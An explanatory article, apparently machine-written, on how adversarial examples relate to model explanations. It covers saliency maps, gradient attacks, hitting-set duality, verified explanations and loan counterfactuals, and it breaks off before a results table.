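# Adversarial examples and model explanations: whether explanations reveal or expose a model's weaknesses

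## What adversarial examples and explanations are, and how they could be linked

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model's output becomes wrong, while the correct answer stays the same. In a well-known case, faint noise added to a photograph of a dog led an image network to label it an ostrich, although a person still sees the same dog. In machine learning, an explanation is an account of which parts of the input or model produced an output. People ask for explanations mainly to judge whether a model relies on sensible things.

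Work on adversarial examples and explanations in deep networks took off around 2013, and both used the same calculus. Training a neural network involves computing how its output changes when its internal weights change slightly. The same method can compute how the output changes when the weights stay fixed and the input changes slightly. This gradient with respect to the input works as an explanation because it shows which pixels the output is sensitive to. An attacker can use the same information to decide which pixels to change. It is less clear whether the two subjects share more than this calculation, and who gains from the link.

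### Adversarial examples

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The earliest work it lists dates from 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown that the linear classifiers in spam filters have adversarial examples. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and independently Battista Biggio and colleagues, used gradients to find adversarial examples in neural networks.

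*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example, which sets two conditions on a change δ to an input x. The class that the network ranks highest for x + δ must differ from the correct class, and the size of δ must not exceed a small number ε, called the perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the usual budget allows each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its range. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no δ meets both conditions. One ordinary network in the study classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

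There are several ways to measure the size of δ. The CIFAR-10 budget uses the max norm, which is the largest change to any single feature, regardless of how many features change. Other budgets limit the Euclidean length of δ or the number of features changed. The choice of measure determines which features an attack uses.

The budget is an imperfect proxy for the requirement that the correct answer stay the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to small bounded changes as a necessary but not a sufficient condition for robustness, and one that remains largely unmet after a decade of work. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, point out that the budget also leaves out visible tampering, such as a conspicuous patch stuck onto a scene. For language models, there is no natural measure of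 distance between inputs. The budget is useful for image classifiers because it excludes uninteresting attacks, such as changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, but a harmful answer from a chatbot is a failure whatever prompt produced it.

Researchers also differ on what must go wrong for an input to count as adversarial. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish definitions that require the prediction to change, to be wrong for the altered input, or to be wrong by the original input's label. These definitions nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the changes are tiny, but they differ for larger changes. If a loan applicant's income is raised far enough, for example, the decision should change, so a changed prediction is no longer an error.

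How an attacker finds δ depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to send it queries or build an imitation and attack that instead. Attacking an imitation often works because an adversarial example made for one model frequently fools another. In both cases the attacker changes only the input to a finished model, so NIST classifies these attacks as evasion, which happens at deployment time. In a poisoning attack, by contrast, someone tampers with the training data or the model itself before deployment.

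### Kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each input feature a score for its influence on the output. For an image, these scores form a saliency map. The simplest kind is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a bright pixel in the map as one where a small change would most change the prediction. Raw maps are noisy, so a popular variant, Grad-CAM, takes gradients at a late layer and produces a coarser heatmap. Another common method, LIME, fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for inputs close to the one being explained, and reports the simple model's weights. It needs no gradients.

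A counterfactual explanation gives a person a reason for an outcome by describing a small change to the input that would have led to a different one. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) gives the standard example of a bank that would have granted a loan if the applicant had earned more.

An abductive explanation is a logical explanation made up of a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. For example, if a model rejects every applicant who has both a recent default and no job, those two facts are a complete reason for a rejection, regardless of age or postcode.

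The methods so far describe how outputs depend on inputs. Internal explanations describe the model's parts: what a neuron responds to, which component carries a piece of information, or how the network encodes a concept. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020), an early survey of attacks from the standpoint of interpretation, makes the same distinction, between feature-level and model-level methods.

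Some researchers count adversarial examples as explanations. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists them alongside attributions and counterfactuals, as explanations that show what would break a prediction. It also distinguishes between how faithful an explanation is, meaning how well it matches what the model computes, and how useful it is to a person. More abstract and readable explanations tend to be less faithful.

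### The link in a linear model

A model might score an input by a weighted sum of three features, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), and output "yes" when the score is above zero. For the input (1, 1, 1), the score is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the output is "yes".

The gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights. As an explanation, these weights show that the first feature matters most, the second pulls the other way, and the third has little influence. An attacker can use the same weights to see that lowering the first and third features and raising the second will reduce the score. If each feature may move by at most ε, the score can fall by 2ε + ε + 0.5ε = 3.5ε, so it reaches zero when ε is 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. At ε = 0.44, the input becomes (0.56, 1.44, 0.56) and the score is −0.04, which flips the answer. No attack within the same limit can reduce the score further, because every feature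 has already moved as far as it may in the direction that lowers the score.

With other budgets the same weights give different attacks.

| What the budget limits | Best attack on (1, 1, 1) | Size at which the score reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any feature | Move all three features equally far | 0.43 |
| Euclidean length of the change | Move each feature in proportion to its weight | 0.65 |
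| Number of features changed (one) | Lower the first feature only | 0.75 |

The explanation is most obviously useful to an attacker who can change only one feature. Flipping the answer requires changing the first feature by 0.75, the second by 1.5 or the third by 3, so the more important a feature is, the less the attacker has to change it.

Close to any given input, a linear function approximates a deep network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this approximation to build the first gradient saliency maps for large image networks. They started from the linear case, in which the size of a weight is the importance of a pixel, and interpreted a large gradient as marking the pixels to change "the least to affect the class score the most". They used this to locate the object in the picture, but it also describes an attack. Liu and colleagues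 point out that subtracting the gradient of the class probability from the input attacks the prediction. The standard quick attack, the fast gradient sign method, instead uses the gradient of the training loss, which with the usual loss is the gradient of the class probability multiplied by a negative number. The attack then keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by ε.

However, Simonyan and colleagues display the absolute value of the gradient, so their maps don't show its sign. For colour images, they display only the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. In the three-feature model, someone who knew that the first feature matters most, but not in which direction, might raise it and strengthen the yes answer.

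### When a short list misses the attack

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method and used it to argue that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too linearly, rather than because they are highly non-linear, as others had guessed. If a linear model has n features whose weights have an average size of m, moving every feature by ε in its worst direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. The shift therefore grows with n, even though the max norm of the change stays at ε.

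Suppose a model has 10,000 features with weights of size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and one further feature with a weight of 0.5. Moving each of the 10,000 by 0.01 in the right direction shifts the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which is 200 times the shift of 0.005 from moving the large feature equally far. Yet a list of the ten most important features would show the large one followed by nine of the small ones, chosen arbitrarily because they all tie. A developer who relied on that list would protect the large feature and leave the model open to an attack on the small ones. Testing with random noise wouldn't help much either, because when each small feature moves by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel. The typical shift is then about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attack achieves.

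The full list of 10,001 weights contains the attack, but cutting it down to something a person can take in loses the attack. Sometimes even the full list doesn't help a human reader. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. For this classifier, the signs of the weights give exactly the worst possible max-norm attack. Using this attack to move each pixel by a quarter of its range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Yet when the signs were displayed as a picture, a person could not see what the pattern had to do with 3s and 7s.

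All this depends on the attacker's budget. If it limits the number of features but lets each change a lot, the attacker wants the highest-ranked features. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) used "adversarial saliency maps" to choose which pixels of a handwritten digit to alter. The attack made a network output a chosen digit in 97% of attempts, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average. Defences also depend on the budget. The thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) found that classifiers trained against max-norm attacks do not resist attacks that change only a few pixels.

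Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them, can also shrink the part that a short list of features leaves out. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) proves that, in one-layer models, adversarial training under a max-norm budget tends to concentrate attributions on few features, and reports the same effect in deep networks. This makes sense given the arithmetic above, since a max-norm attacker exploits thousands of tiny weights.

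Goodfellow's sum is correct for any linear model, but it is less successful at explaining why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption and found that networks are less linear along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. In one of several rival theories proposed since, Salvatore and colleagues attribute the problem to the enormous range of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They estimate that this set fills about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions available to a CIFAR-10 image, while real photographs of a class occupy about 20, so any picture lies close to every class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rescaled CIFAR-10 images to different resolutions and confirmed that attacks get easier as the number of pixels grows. But they also found that real image classes violate the assumptions behind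 the leading geometric proofs, and they leave open whether the cause lies in geometry and data or in the architecture of the networks. The many-small-features argument is therefore best taken as showing that a short explanation can miss an attack, not as a settled account of why deep networks fail.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

The linear model supports the claim that explanations and adversarial examples come from the same property of a model. A shared mechanism would not imply that explanations reveal weaknesses to the people defending a model, or that they expose the model to attackers, and either could be true without one. Liu and colleagues put both of these practical claims into one diagram, in which understanding a model leads either to repairing it or to attacking it.

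Whether an explanation reveals anything depends on what a person can read in it. In the model with 10,000 small features, explanations and adversarial examples share the same mechanism completely, yet the short list still misleads the defender. Liu and colleagues note that the two fields have opposing requirements, since an explanation has to be understandable and a perturbation has to escape notice. An explanation can also reveal a weakness without a shared mechanism. If an attribution shows that a spam detector relies on a feature that has little to do with spam and that spammers can easily alter, an analyst who knows something about spammers will see the problem at once. A reassuring explanation is weaker evidence than an alarming one because, according to Liu and colleagues, defects in an explanation indicate "the presence but not the absence of vulnerability". Attackers can also target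 the explanation itself. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) distinguishes attacks that change the explanation but not the prediction from attacks that change the prediction but leave the explanation much the same.

How much an explanation exposes a model depends on what access the attacker already has. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient directly, so a published saliency map adds nothing, even if the map and the attack are perfectly linked. An attacker with black-box access may learn a good deal from an explanation, and Vadillo and colleagues warn that knowing the most relevant features helps an adversary design better attacks. The gain also depends on what the service returns. If it returned exact scores from the three-feature model, four well-chosen queries would recover all the weights without any explanation. If it returned only yes or no, recovering the weights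 would take far more queries, so an explanation that listed the weights would help the attacker much more.

An explanation that reveals one flaw in ten may also help an attacker much more than a defender, because the attacker needs only one weakness that works, while the defender would like to find them all. A developer might respond by computing explanations in-house and publishing none, but this may not be enough. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports that attackers can derive their own explanations from a model, and that some attacks using these keep working after the provider has switched off its explanation service.

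## A theorem: complete explanations and counterexamples determine each other

A linear model's weights both explain its predictions and show how to attack it, but most models in use are not linear. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves a connection between the two that holds for any classifier, from a short list of rules to a deep network. The proof requires explanations that guarantee the prediction without exception.

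### Sets of feature values that break each other

An absolute explanation of a prediction is an abductive explanation not tied to a particular input, so it covers every input that has its feature values. A counterexample to the prediction is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees some other prediction, where "minimal" means that dropping any one value would lose the guarantee. Two sets break each other if they give conflicting values to at least one feature.

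Every explanation of a prediction breaks every counterexample to it (Theorem 1). To see why, suppose that an explanation and a counterexample did not conflict on any feature. Some input would then contain both sets of values. The model would have to give this input the original prediction because of the explanation and a different one because of the counterexample. A classifier gives each input only one prediction, so the explanation and the counterexample must conflict on some feature. The proof assumes only that each input has one prediction and that features can take any combination of values, so it does not depend on how the model works internally.

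A stronger result is that the complete list of explanations consists of exactly the minimal sets of values that break every counterexample. Suppose a set breaks every counterexample, but some input containing the set gets a different prediction. Dropping values from that input for as long as the remaining ones still rule out the original prediction would leave a counterexample. The input would then contain both the set and a counterexample, which is impossible because the two conflict. Any set that breaks every counterexample therefore guarantees the prediction, and the minimal sets that do so are the explanations. The same argument in reverse gives the complete list of counterexamples from the explanations.

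This is a form of hitting-set duality. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in some collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave it sharing none with at least one of those sets. Ignatiev and colleagues trace the idea to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

### The restaurant example

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a textbook problem, which is to predict whether a customer will wait for a table at a restaurant. There are ten features, including the day, the price and the number of patrons. A standard tool learned five rules from the data:

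- If the restaurant has some patrons (it is neither empty nor full) and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes, the customer waits.
- If it is the weekend, the price is below $$$ and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes, the customer waits.
- If it is a weekday and the restaurant is empty or full, the customer leaves.
- If the estimated wait is over 60 minutes, the customer leaves.
- If the restaurant is empty or full and the price is $$$, the customer leaves.

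Every condition in each of these rules is necessary, so the two "waits" rules are the explanations for waiting and the three "leaves" rules are the counterexamples. The table shows where each explanation conflicts with each counterexample.

| Counterexample | Conflict with {some patrons, at most 60 minutes} | Conflict with {weekend, below $$$, at most 60 minutes} |
|---|---|---|
| {weekday, empty or full} | Patrons | Day |
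| {over 60 minutes} | Estimated wait | Estimated wait |
| {empty or full, $$$} | Patrons | Price |

Someone who had only the explanations could work out the counterexamples by contradicting one value from each explanation. One explanation has two values and the other has three, so there are six ways to do this. Three of the six contradict the estimated wait and another value, although contradicting the wait alone would be enough. The other three are the counterexamples in the table.

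A single explanation reveals much less. It shows that any change that makes the customer leave must alter at least one of the listed values, but altering one may not be enough. For example, suppose a cheap restaurant with some patrons and a short wait fills up on a weekend. The explanation {some patrons, at most 60 minutes} no longer applies, but the other one does, so the customer still waits. An attacker who had seen only the explanation about patrons might waste effort on changing how full the restaurant is.

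### From a counterexample to an adversarial example

A counterexample specifies only some of an input's features. Theorem 2 shows that if we take the counterexample nearest to a given input and copy the remaining features from that input, we get the closest input with a different prediction.

The model predicts that the paper's sample customer, who comes on a weekday to a French restaurant with some patrons, $$$ prices and an estimated wait of 0–10 minutes, will wait. Because it is a weekday and the price is $$$, the customer already matches half of each of two counterexamples. Changing the patrons to "full" completes both, and raising the estimated wait above 60 minutes completes the remaining one. No other single change alters the prediction, since the customer waits whenever there are some patrons and the wait is at most an hour. The explanation valid within one change is therefore the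 pair {patrons, estimated wait}. For this customer, the pair remains sufficient however many of the other eight features change.

Ignatiev and colleagues use "adversarial example" for the closest input that gets a different prediction, even if the new prediction is right. For example, a model is not making a mistake if it predicts that a customer who is told to wait over an hour will leave.

### Finding the sets in a neural network

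A neural network has no explicit rules to inspect, so Ignatiev and colleagues use a solver, a program that can decide whether a set of feature values guarantees a prediction. Their algorithm first tries the empty set as an explanation. When a candidate set doesn't guarantee the prediction, the solver supplies an input with a different prediction, and the algorithm reduces this input to a counterexample. The next candidate is a smallest set that breaks every counterexample found so far.

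On the restaurant rules, the algorithm might first find the counterexamples {over 60 minutes} and then {weekday, empty or full}. The candidate {some patrons, at most 60 minutes} breaks both and passes the check, so it is an explanation. The candidate {weekend, at most 60 minutes} also breaks both, but fails the check for a full restaurant with $$$ prices. The algorithm gets the last counterexample from this failure and then finds the other explanation.

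The method takes a lot of computation. Checking a candidate and finding the next one are both NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. The number of explanations can also grow exponentially with the number of features.

The team trained networks to tell handwritten 5s from 6s, two digits that look alike. They reduced every pixel to black or white and let only a small patch of each image vary, choosing pixels that they expected to matter. The patch had 20 pixels for an image of a 5 and 7 for an image of a 6. In the image of the 5, each of the 20 pixels was an explanation on its own. As long as that pixel was black, the network answered 5 whatever the colors of the other 19. The theorem implies that the only possible counterexample has all 20 pixels white. The algorithm found this image, and the network classified it as a 6. For the 6, there were seven one-pixel explanations, each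 requiring a white pixel, and the only counterexample had all seven black.

These two images illustrate the theorem, which needs no experimental support. They also show how far the problem had to be shrunk. A patch of 20 black-or-white pixels has about a million possible settings, while a full image of 784 such pixels has about 10^236. Because the pixels outside the patch stay fixed, each explanation holds only for variations on one image.

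### Explanations within a distance

An attacker usually starts from a particular input and has a limited perturbation budget, whereas absolute explanations cover every possible input. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, note that the 2019 theorem does not directly apply to explanations of a single prediction, and add the distance to the definitions. For an input v and a budget ε:

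- A distance-restricted abductive explanation is a minimal set of features such that, if they keep their values in v, no change to the other features within ε alters the prediction.
- A distance-restricted contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features such that some change to these features alone, within ε, does alter the prediction.

An abductive explanation is thus a minimal set of features that, when held fixed, rules out any adversarial example within distance ε. Every adversarial example within ε changes a set of features that contains a contrastive explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that hitting-set duality holds at every fixed ε, meaning that the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa.

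The earlier linear model has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and gives the input (1, 1, 1) a score of 1.5. An attack must lower this score to zero, but with a budget of ε, it can lower the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights on the features that are free to change.

| ε | Contrastive explanations | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | None | The empty set |
| 0.44 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2} and {3} |
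| 0.70 | {1, 2} and {1, 3} | {1} and {2, 3} |
| 0.80 | {1} | {1} |

At ε = 0.40 no attack succeeds, so no feature needs to be fixed and the explanation is empty. At ε = 0.44 an attack has to move all three features, so fixing any one of them prevents it. Even the third feature, which has the smallest weight, is then a complete explanation by itself. An exact explanation is therefore a set of features that prevents every attack within the budget when fixed, whether or not those features are the most important.

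With these definitions, one can compute explanations using a robustness checker, a program that decides whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance. The procedure starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each feature, it runs the checker to see whether an adversarial example now exists. If so, it fixes that feature again; otherwise, it leaves the feature free. The features still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation, and finding it takes one check per feature.

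The explanation depends on the order in which the features are freed. In the linear model at ε = 0.70, the order 1, 2, 3 gives the explanation {2, 3}, while the reverse order gives {1}. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that robustness checkers are better used to compute explanations than to certify models as robust. With continuous features, any classifier that gives more than one answer will give different answers to some inputs that are arbitrarily close together, so it can't be robust at every input. This is a good argument against certifying a model as robust everywhere, but a model can still be robust around the inputs that someone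 cares about.

### How large a model the methods can handle

Before 2023, exact methods could explain networks with about 20 ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Huang and Marques-Silva used a robustness checker called Marabou on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network had 300 ReLUs but only five input features, so an explanation took five checks. They allowed up to 4,800 seconds per check. If the checker runs out of time, the procedure keeps the feature fixed, so the resulting set still guarantees the prediction within the distance but may not be minimal.

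Images have far more features, so they need far more checks. In *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2024) ran 30 processes in parallel to find contrastive explanations for five networks that classify digits or traffic signs. Average times ranged from 18 seconds to about 16 minutes. On three of the five networks, a non-parallel search found no explanation for any test within four hours. The explanations were long, averaging 572 of the 784 pixels for the largest digit network. An attack through such a set adds up small changes to many features, like the attack on 10,000 small weights.

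*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses the largest networks so far. The biggest has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters, which is still far smaller than a language model with billions of parameters. With the standard procedure, an explanation for a digit image took almost four hours on average and contained 452 pixels. The checker ran out of time on every one of those pixels without finding a successful attack, so some of them may not have belonged in the explanation.

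De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the procedure to record unresolved pixels as "unknown" and let them keep varying during later checks, so the search for attacks can change more pixels. For the same digit images, it took about 74 minutes on average and found an attack for 207 pixels, leaving 249 unknown. These averages cover only three images, but with the two groups separated, readers can see which pixels have a demonstrated effect and which are included because the computer ran out of time.

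Boumazouza and colleagues give up exact minimality to gain speed. Their method encloses the network's output between linear bounds, so the pixels' worst-case contributions can be added up, as in the linear model. It frees many pixels at once if their contributions total less than the available margin. Checking each pixel separately wouldn't be enough, because two pixels can change the prediction together even if neither can alone.

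They applied this to a small residual network, a design with shortcut connections between layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. The new method's main search took about 32 minutes per image, and the explanations it produced guarantee the prediction within the distance. But they contained on average between 548 and 783 of the 1,024 pixels, depending on the configuration, so a person can learn little from reading them.

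### Where the theorem stops applying

Deriving every possible attack requires the complete list of explanations, which is infeasible to compute for image networks. Izza and Marques-Silva listed 100 contrastive explanations per image for two of their networks, and the full list may be exponentially longer. One exact explanation is still enough to conclude that any attack within the budget must change at least one of the features in that explanation. When the explanation covers more than half the image, this hardly narrows the attacker's or the defender's search.

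The theorem does not cover most explanations that people use. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, classes saliency maps, LIME and SHAP as methods without guarantees. (SHAP scores features by approximating Shapley values, which divide credit among players in game theory.) He describes an explanation of a declined loan that was equally consistent with an approved one. An explanation like that fails to break some counterexample, so it cannot rule out attacks.

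When Izza and Marques-Silva used LIME scores to order the pixels in their search, many high-scoring pixels were missing from the exact explanation, and some low-scoring ones were in it. A LIME ranking therefore cannot substitute for the sets in the theorem. LIME may still have judged the pixels' importance correctly, because a prediction can have many exact explanations, and in the linear model at ε = 0.44 one of them consists of the least important feature alone.

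Finally, an absolute counterexample may be far from every input that the model will ever receive. A distance restriction keeps the search close to a real input, but Izza and Marques-Silva note that rigorous checkers still normally treat all points within that distance as possible, even those that could not occur.

Theorem 1 assumes that features can take any combination of values, so ruling out unrealistic inputs can make it fail. Suppose that restaurants with $$$ prices always have some patrons. The pair {$$$, at most 60 minutes} then guarantees that the customer waits, so it becomes an explanation. {Weekday, empty or full} is still a counterexample. The two sets share no feature, so they do not break each other, and the theorem as stated fails. To restore it, the definition of breaking would have to count conflicts that follow from facts about restaurants as well as direct conflicts between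 values.

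## Loan decisions: counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples compared

Ignatiev and colleagues used the term "adversarial example" for the closest input that gets a different prediction. In research on automated decisions, such an input counts as an explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that a bank should tell a rejected applicant, for example, that their income was £30,000 and that they would have got the loan with £45,000. The applicant can use this statement without understanding the model, and the bank doesn't need to reveal how the model works. Wachter and colleagues hoped that such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

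### One search for both

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes down a problem whose solutions can serve as either an explanation or an attack:

minimise d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

- x is the original input, such as the loan application, and x′ is the altered version that the search is looking for.
- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs, so it penalises large changes.
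- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, and y is the output that someone wants, such as an approval.
- d′(f(x′), y) is the distance between these two outputs, so it penalises changes that fail to produce the desired result.
- λ sets how much the output matters compared with the size of the change.

If λ is very small, the best solution may be to change nothing. Wachter and colleagues therefore raise λ step by step until the output is close enough to y.

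As with attacks, the choice of distance measure affects which features change. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

They tried several distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and admission test score. For each student, they searched for a change that would bring the predicted grade to the average. With plain Euclidean distance, the search produced race values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the data record race as 0 or 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search proposed impossible grade-point averages, including −1.6 and 8.4. With the recommended distance, the grade-point averages stayed the same. The explanation for one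 black student was then that the model would have predicted an average grade if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the test.

This explanation shows that the network's prediction depends on race. However, Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that left race out would not have shown that race was irrelevant.

### One applicant, two readings

Freiesleben's main example is a loan applicant who reports her salary, her number of open loans and her number of pets. In an invented model for this example, she gets 0.2 points for every £1,000 of salary, loses 2 points for each open loan, gains 1.5 points for each pet, and loses a fixed 5 points. The bank approves anyone who scores zero or more. The applicant earns £30,000 and has two loans and no pets, so she scores 6 − 4 + 0 − 5 = −3 and is rejected.

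Suppose that the typical variation is £10,000 for salary, one for loans and one for pets. Three of the changes that would bring her score to exactly zero are:

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| £15,000 more salary | 1.5 |
| £5,000 more salary and one loan fewer | 1.5 |
| Two more pets | 2.0 |

The two changes at distance 1.5 are the closest possible, and either would make a sensible explanation. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one, although one may be much easier for the applicant to achieve.

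The applicant could also get the loan by claiming two pets she doesn't have, which the bank is unlikely to check. If she couldn't have repaid the loan before, she still can't, so the approval is a mistake. The model gives a higher score for both more salary and more pets, but salary affects whether people repay their loans and pets presumably don't.

### The dispute over what separates them

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", but they see two differences in practice. Most attacks make small changes to many features, while a useful explanation changes only a few features. A counterfactual should also describe a "possible world", but adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images.

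Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both differences. Some attacks alter only one pixel and still explain nothing. Others keep working after someone prints the altered image and photographs it, so such images are clearly possible. Browne and Swift conclude that the two procedures are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in what the features mean. People understand income, but learning that an image would no longer be classified as a building if one pixel were redder doesn't help them. On this view, counterfactuals could explain image classifiers if researchers found internal features with clear meanings, such as a neuron that responds to hubcaps.

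The pet example is a problem for this account because everyone understands what a pet is, yet adding two pets to the application is an attack. Freiesleben makes a similar objection, citing attacks on tables of financial data that deliberately alter features experts consider irrelevant. Meaningful features may be necessary for a good explanation, but changing them can still be an attack.

Freiesleben argues that the two concepts can't be identical because of what would happen with a perfect classifier. Such a model would still have counterfactuals, since some image of a 9 is the closest one to a given 3. But it would have no adversarial examples, because it never makes a mistake. He therefore defines the two as follows:

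- A counterfactual is an input with a different prediction that is as close as possible to the original.
- An adversarial is an input with a different prediction that lies within a chosen distance ε of the original and that the model gets wrong.

Requiring a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original applicant keeps irrelevant changes out of the explanation. Suppose a pay rise alone would get a rejected woman's loan approved, but the bank's counterfactual also changes her gender to male. She would conclude that her gender counted against her, even if it had no effect. An attacker has no such reason to seek the smallest change, and a somewhat larger one often works more reliably.

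By these definitions, the two extra pets are not a counterfactual, because closer changes exist. They are an adversarial example if ε is above 2 and the applicant would default. If she would have repaid, the original rejection was the mistake and her lie corrects it, so the pets aren't an adversarial example. A real pay rise could be one if it gets her approved for a loan she still can't repay, because Freiesleben's distinction depends on whether the model is wrong, regardless of whether the applicant is honest.

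Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to produce sensible explanations for loan decisions but attacks on image classifiers. Real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images from different classes lie far apart, so the closest input with a different label is probably one the model has never learned to handle. Loan data have fewer features and simpler relationships between them, and a search that changes only a few features often leaves those relationships intact. He doubts that a better distance measure would fully solve the problem for images, because many adversarial images look identical to the originals and any reasonable measure would count them as close.

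More recent work tends to emphasise plausibility, meaning that the altered input should look like real data. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) lists plausibility among the additional properties that distinguish counterfactuals, but finds that very few methods prioritise it. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), a search for a visual counterfactual can turn into an adversarial attack, because an adversarial image often meets the requirements of changing the prediction and staying close to the original. Requiring plausibility rules out such images. This works well when the image is covered in faint noise, but it doesn't rule out an applicant with two pets, who is plausible. Freiesleben points out that attackers may also want realistic inputs, because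 they are harder to spot.

Whether the model is wrong seems to be the best way to tell adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations, but it is often hard to check. A bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Browne and Swift argue that a loan decision has no independent ground truth at all, because the decision itself determines what happens. Freiesleben concedes that attacks on images often achieve misclassification more or less by accident, and that he has no formal definition of misclassification that works without the true labels. He suggests that it could be defined as occurring when a small change to causally irrelevant features alters the prediction. This would handle the pets example, but it requires knowing which features cause people to repay, and it may not make sense to ask whether an individual pixel is causally relevant.

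### When the methods give the same answer

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared specific methods instead of definitions. They compared Wachter's search with two standard attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Their analysis uses Euclidean distance and assumes that the model is linear, or close to linear near the input.

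Let w be the model's list of weights, ‖w‖² the sum of their squares, and m the amount by which the score has to rise. In the notation used above, each method changes the input in proportion to w:

| Method | Change to the input |
|---|---|
| Wachter's search | m · w / (1/λ + ‖w‖²) |
| DeepFool | m · w / ‖w‖², if the target is a score of zero |
| Carlini–Wagner | c · w, where c is the weight that the attack puts on changing the output |

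As λ grows, 1/λ approaches zero and the answer from Wachter's search approaches DeepFool's. The Carlini–Wagner attack also gives DeepFool's answer if c equals m/‖w‖². Pawelczyk and colleagues state that the match is exact at a particular value of λ, but their derivation omits a factor. Correcting this shows that the match is exact only in the limit.

With features measured in units of typical variation, the weights for our applicant are 2 for salary, −2 for loans and 1.5 for pets, and m is 3. The shared answer is a pay rise of about £5,900, 0.59 fewer loans and 0.44 more pets. This is the closest point in Euclidean distance, but a bank could not reasonably send it to a customer because it changes every feature and includes fractions of loans and pets.

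Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper bounds on how far apart the answers can be. The bounds are smaller when the applicant is already close to approval and when the model's gradient is small. They held in every experiment, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree, because the bounds can be very loose. With λ = 1, Wachter's search and DeepFool propose changes to our applicant that differ by 0.08, while the bound is 8.7. As λ rises, the bound grows, although the actual difference shrinks to zero.

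The paper also compares C-CHVAE, which produces counterfactuals, with NAE ("natural adversarial example"), which produces attacks. Both use a generative model to search only among realistic inputs. If they use the same generative model and C-CHVAE is allowed to change every feature, they solve the same problem.

The experiments used census records for predicting income, records of criminal defendants for predicting bail decisions, and German credit applications. To see whether two methods agree on which features to change most, Pawelczyk and colleagues calculated rank correlations, where 1 means that the order is identical and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. These are the averages for a neural network on the census data:

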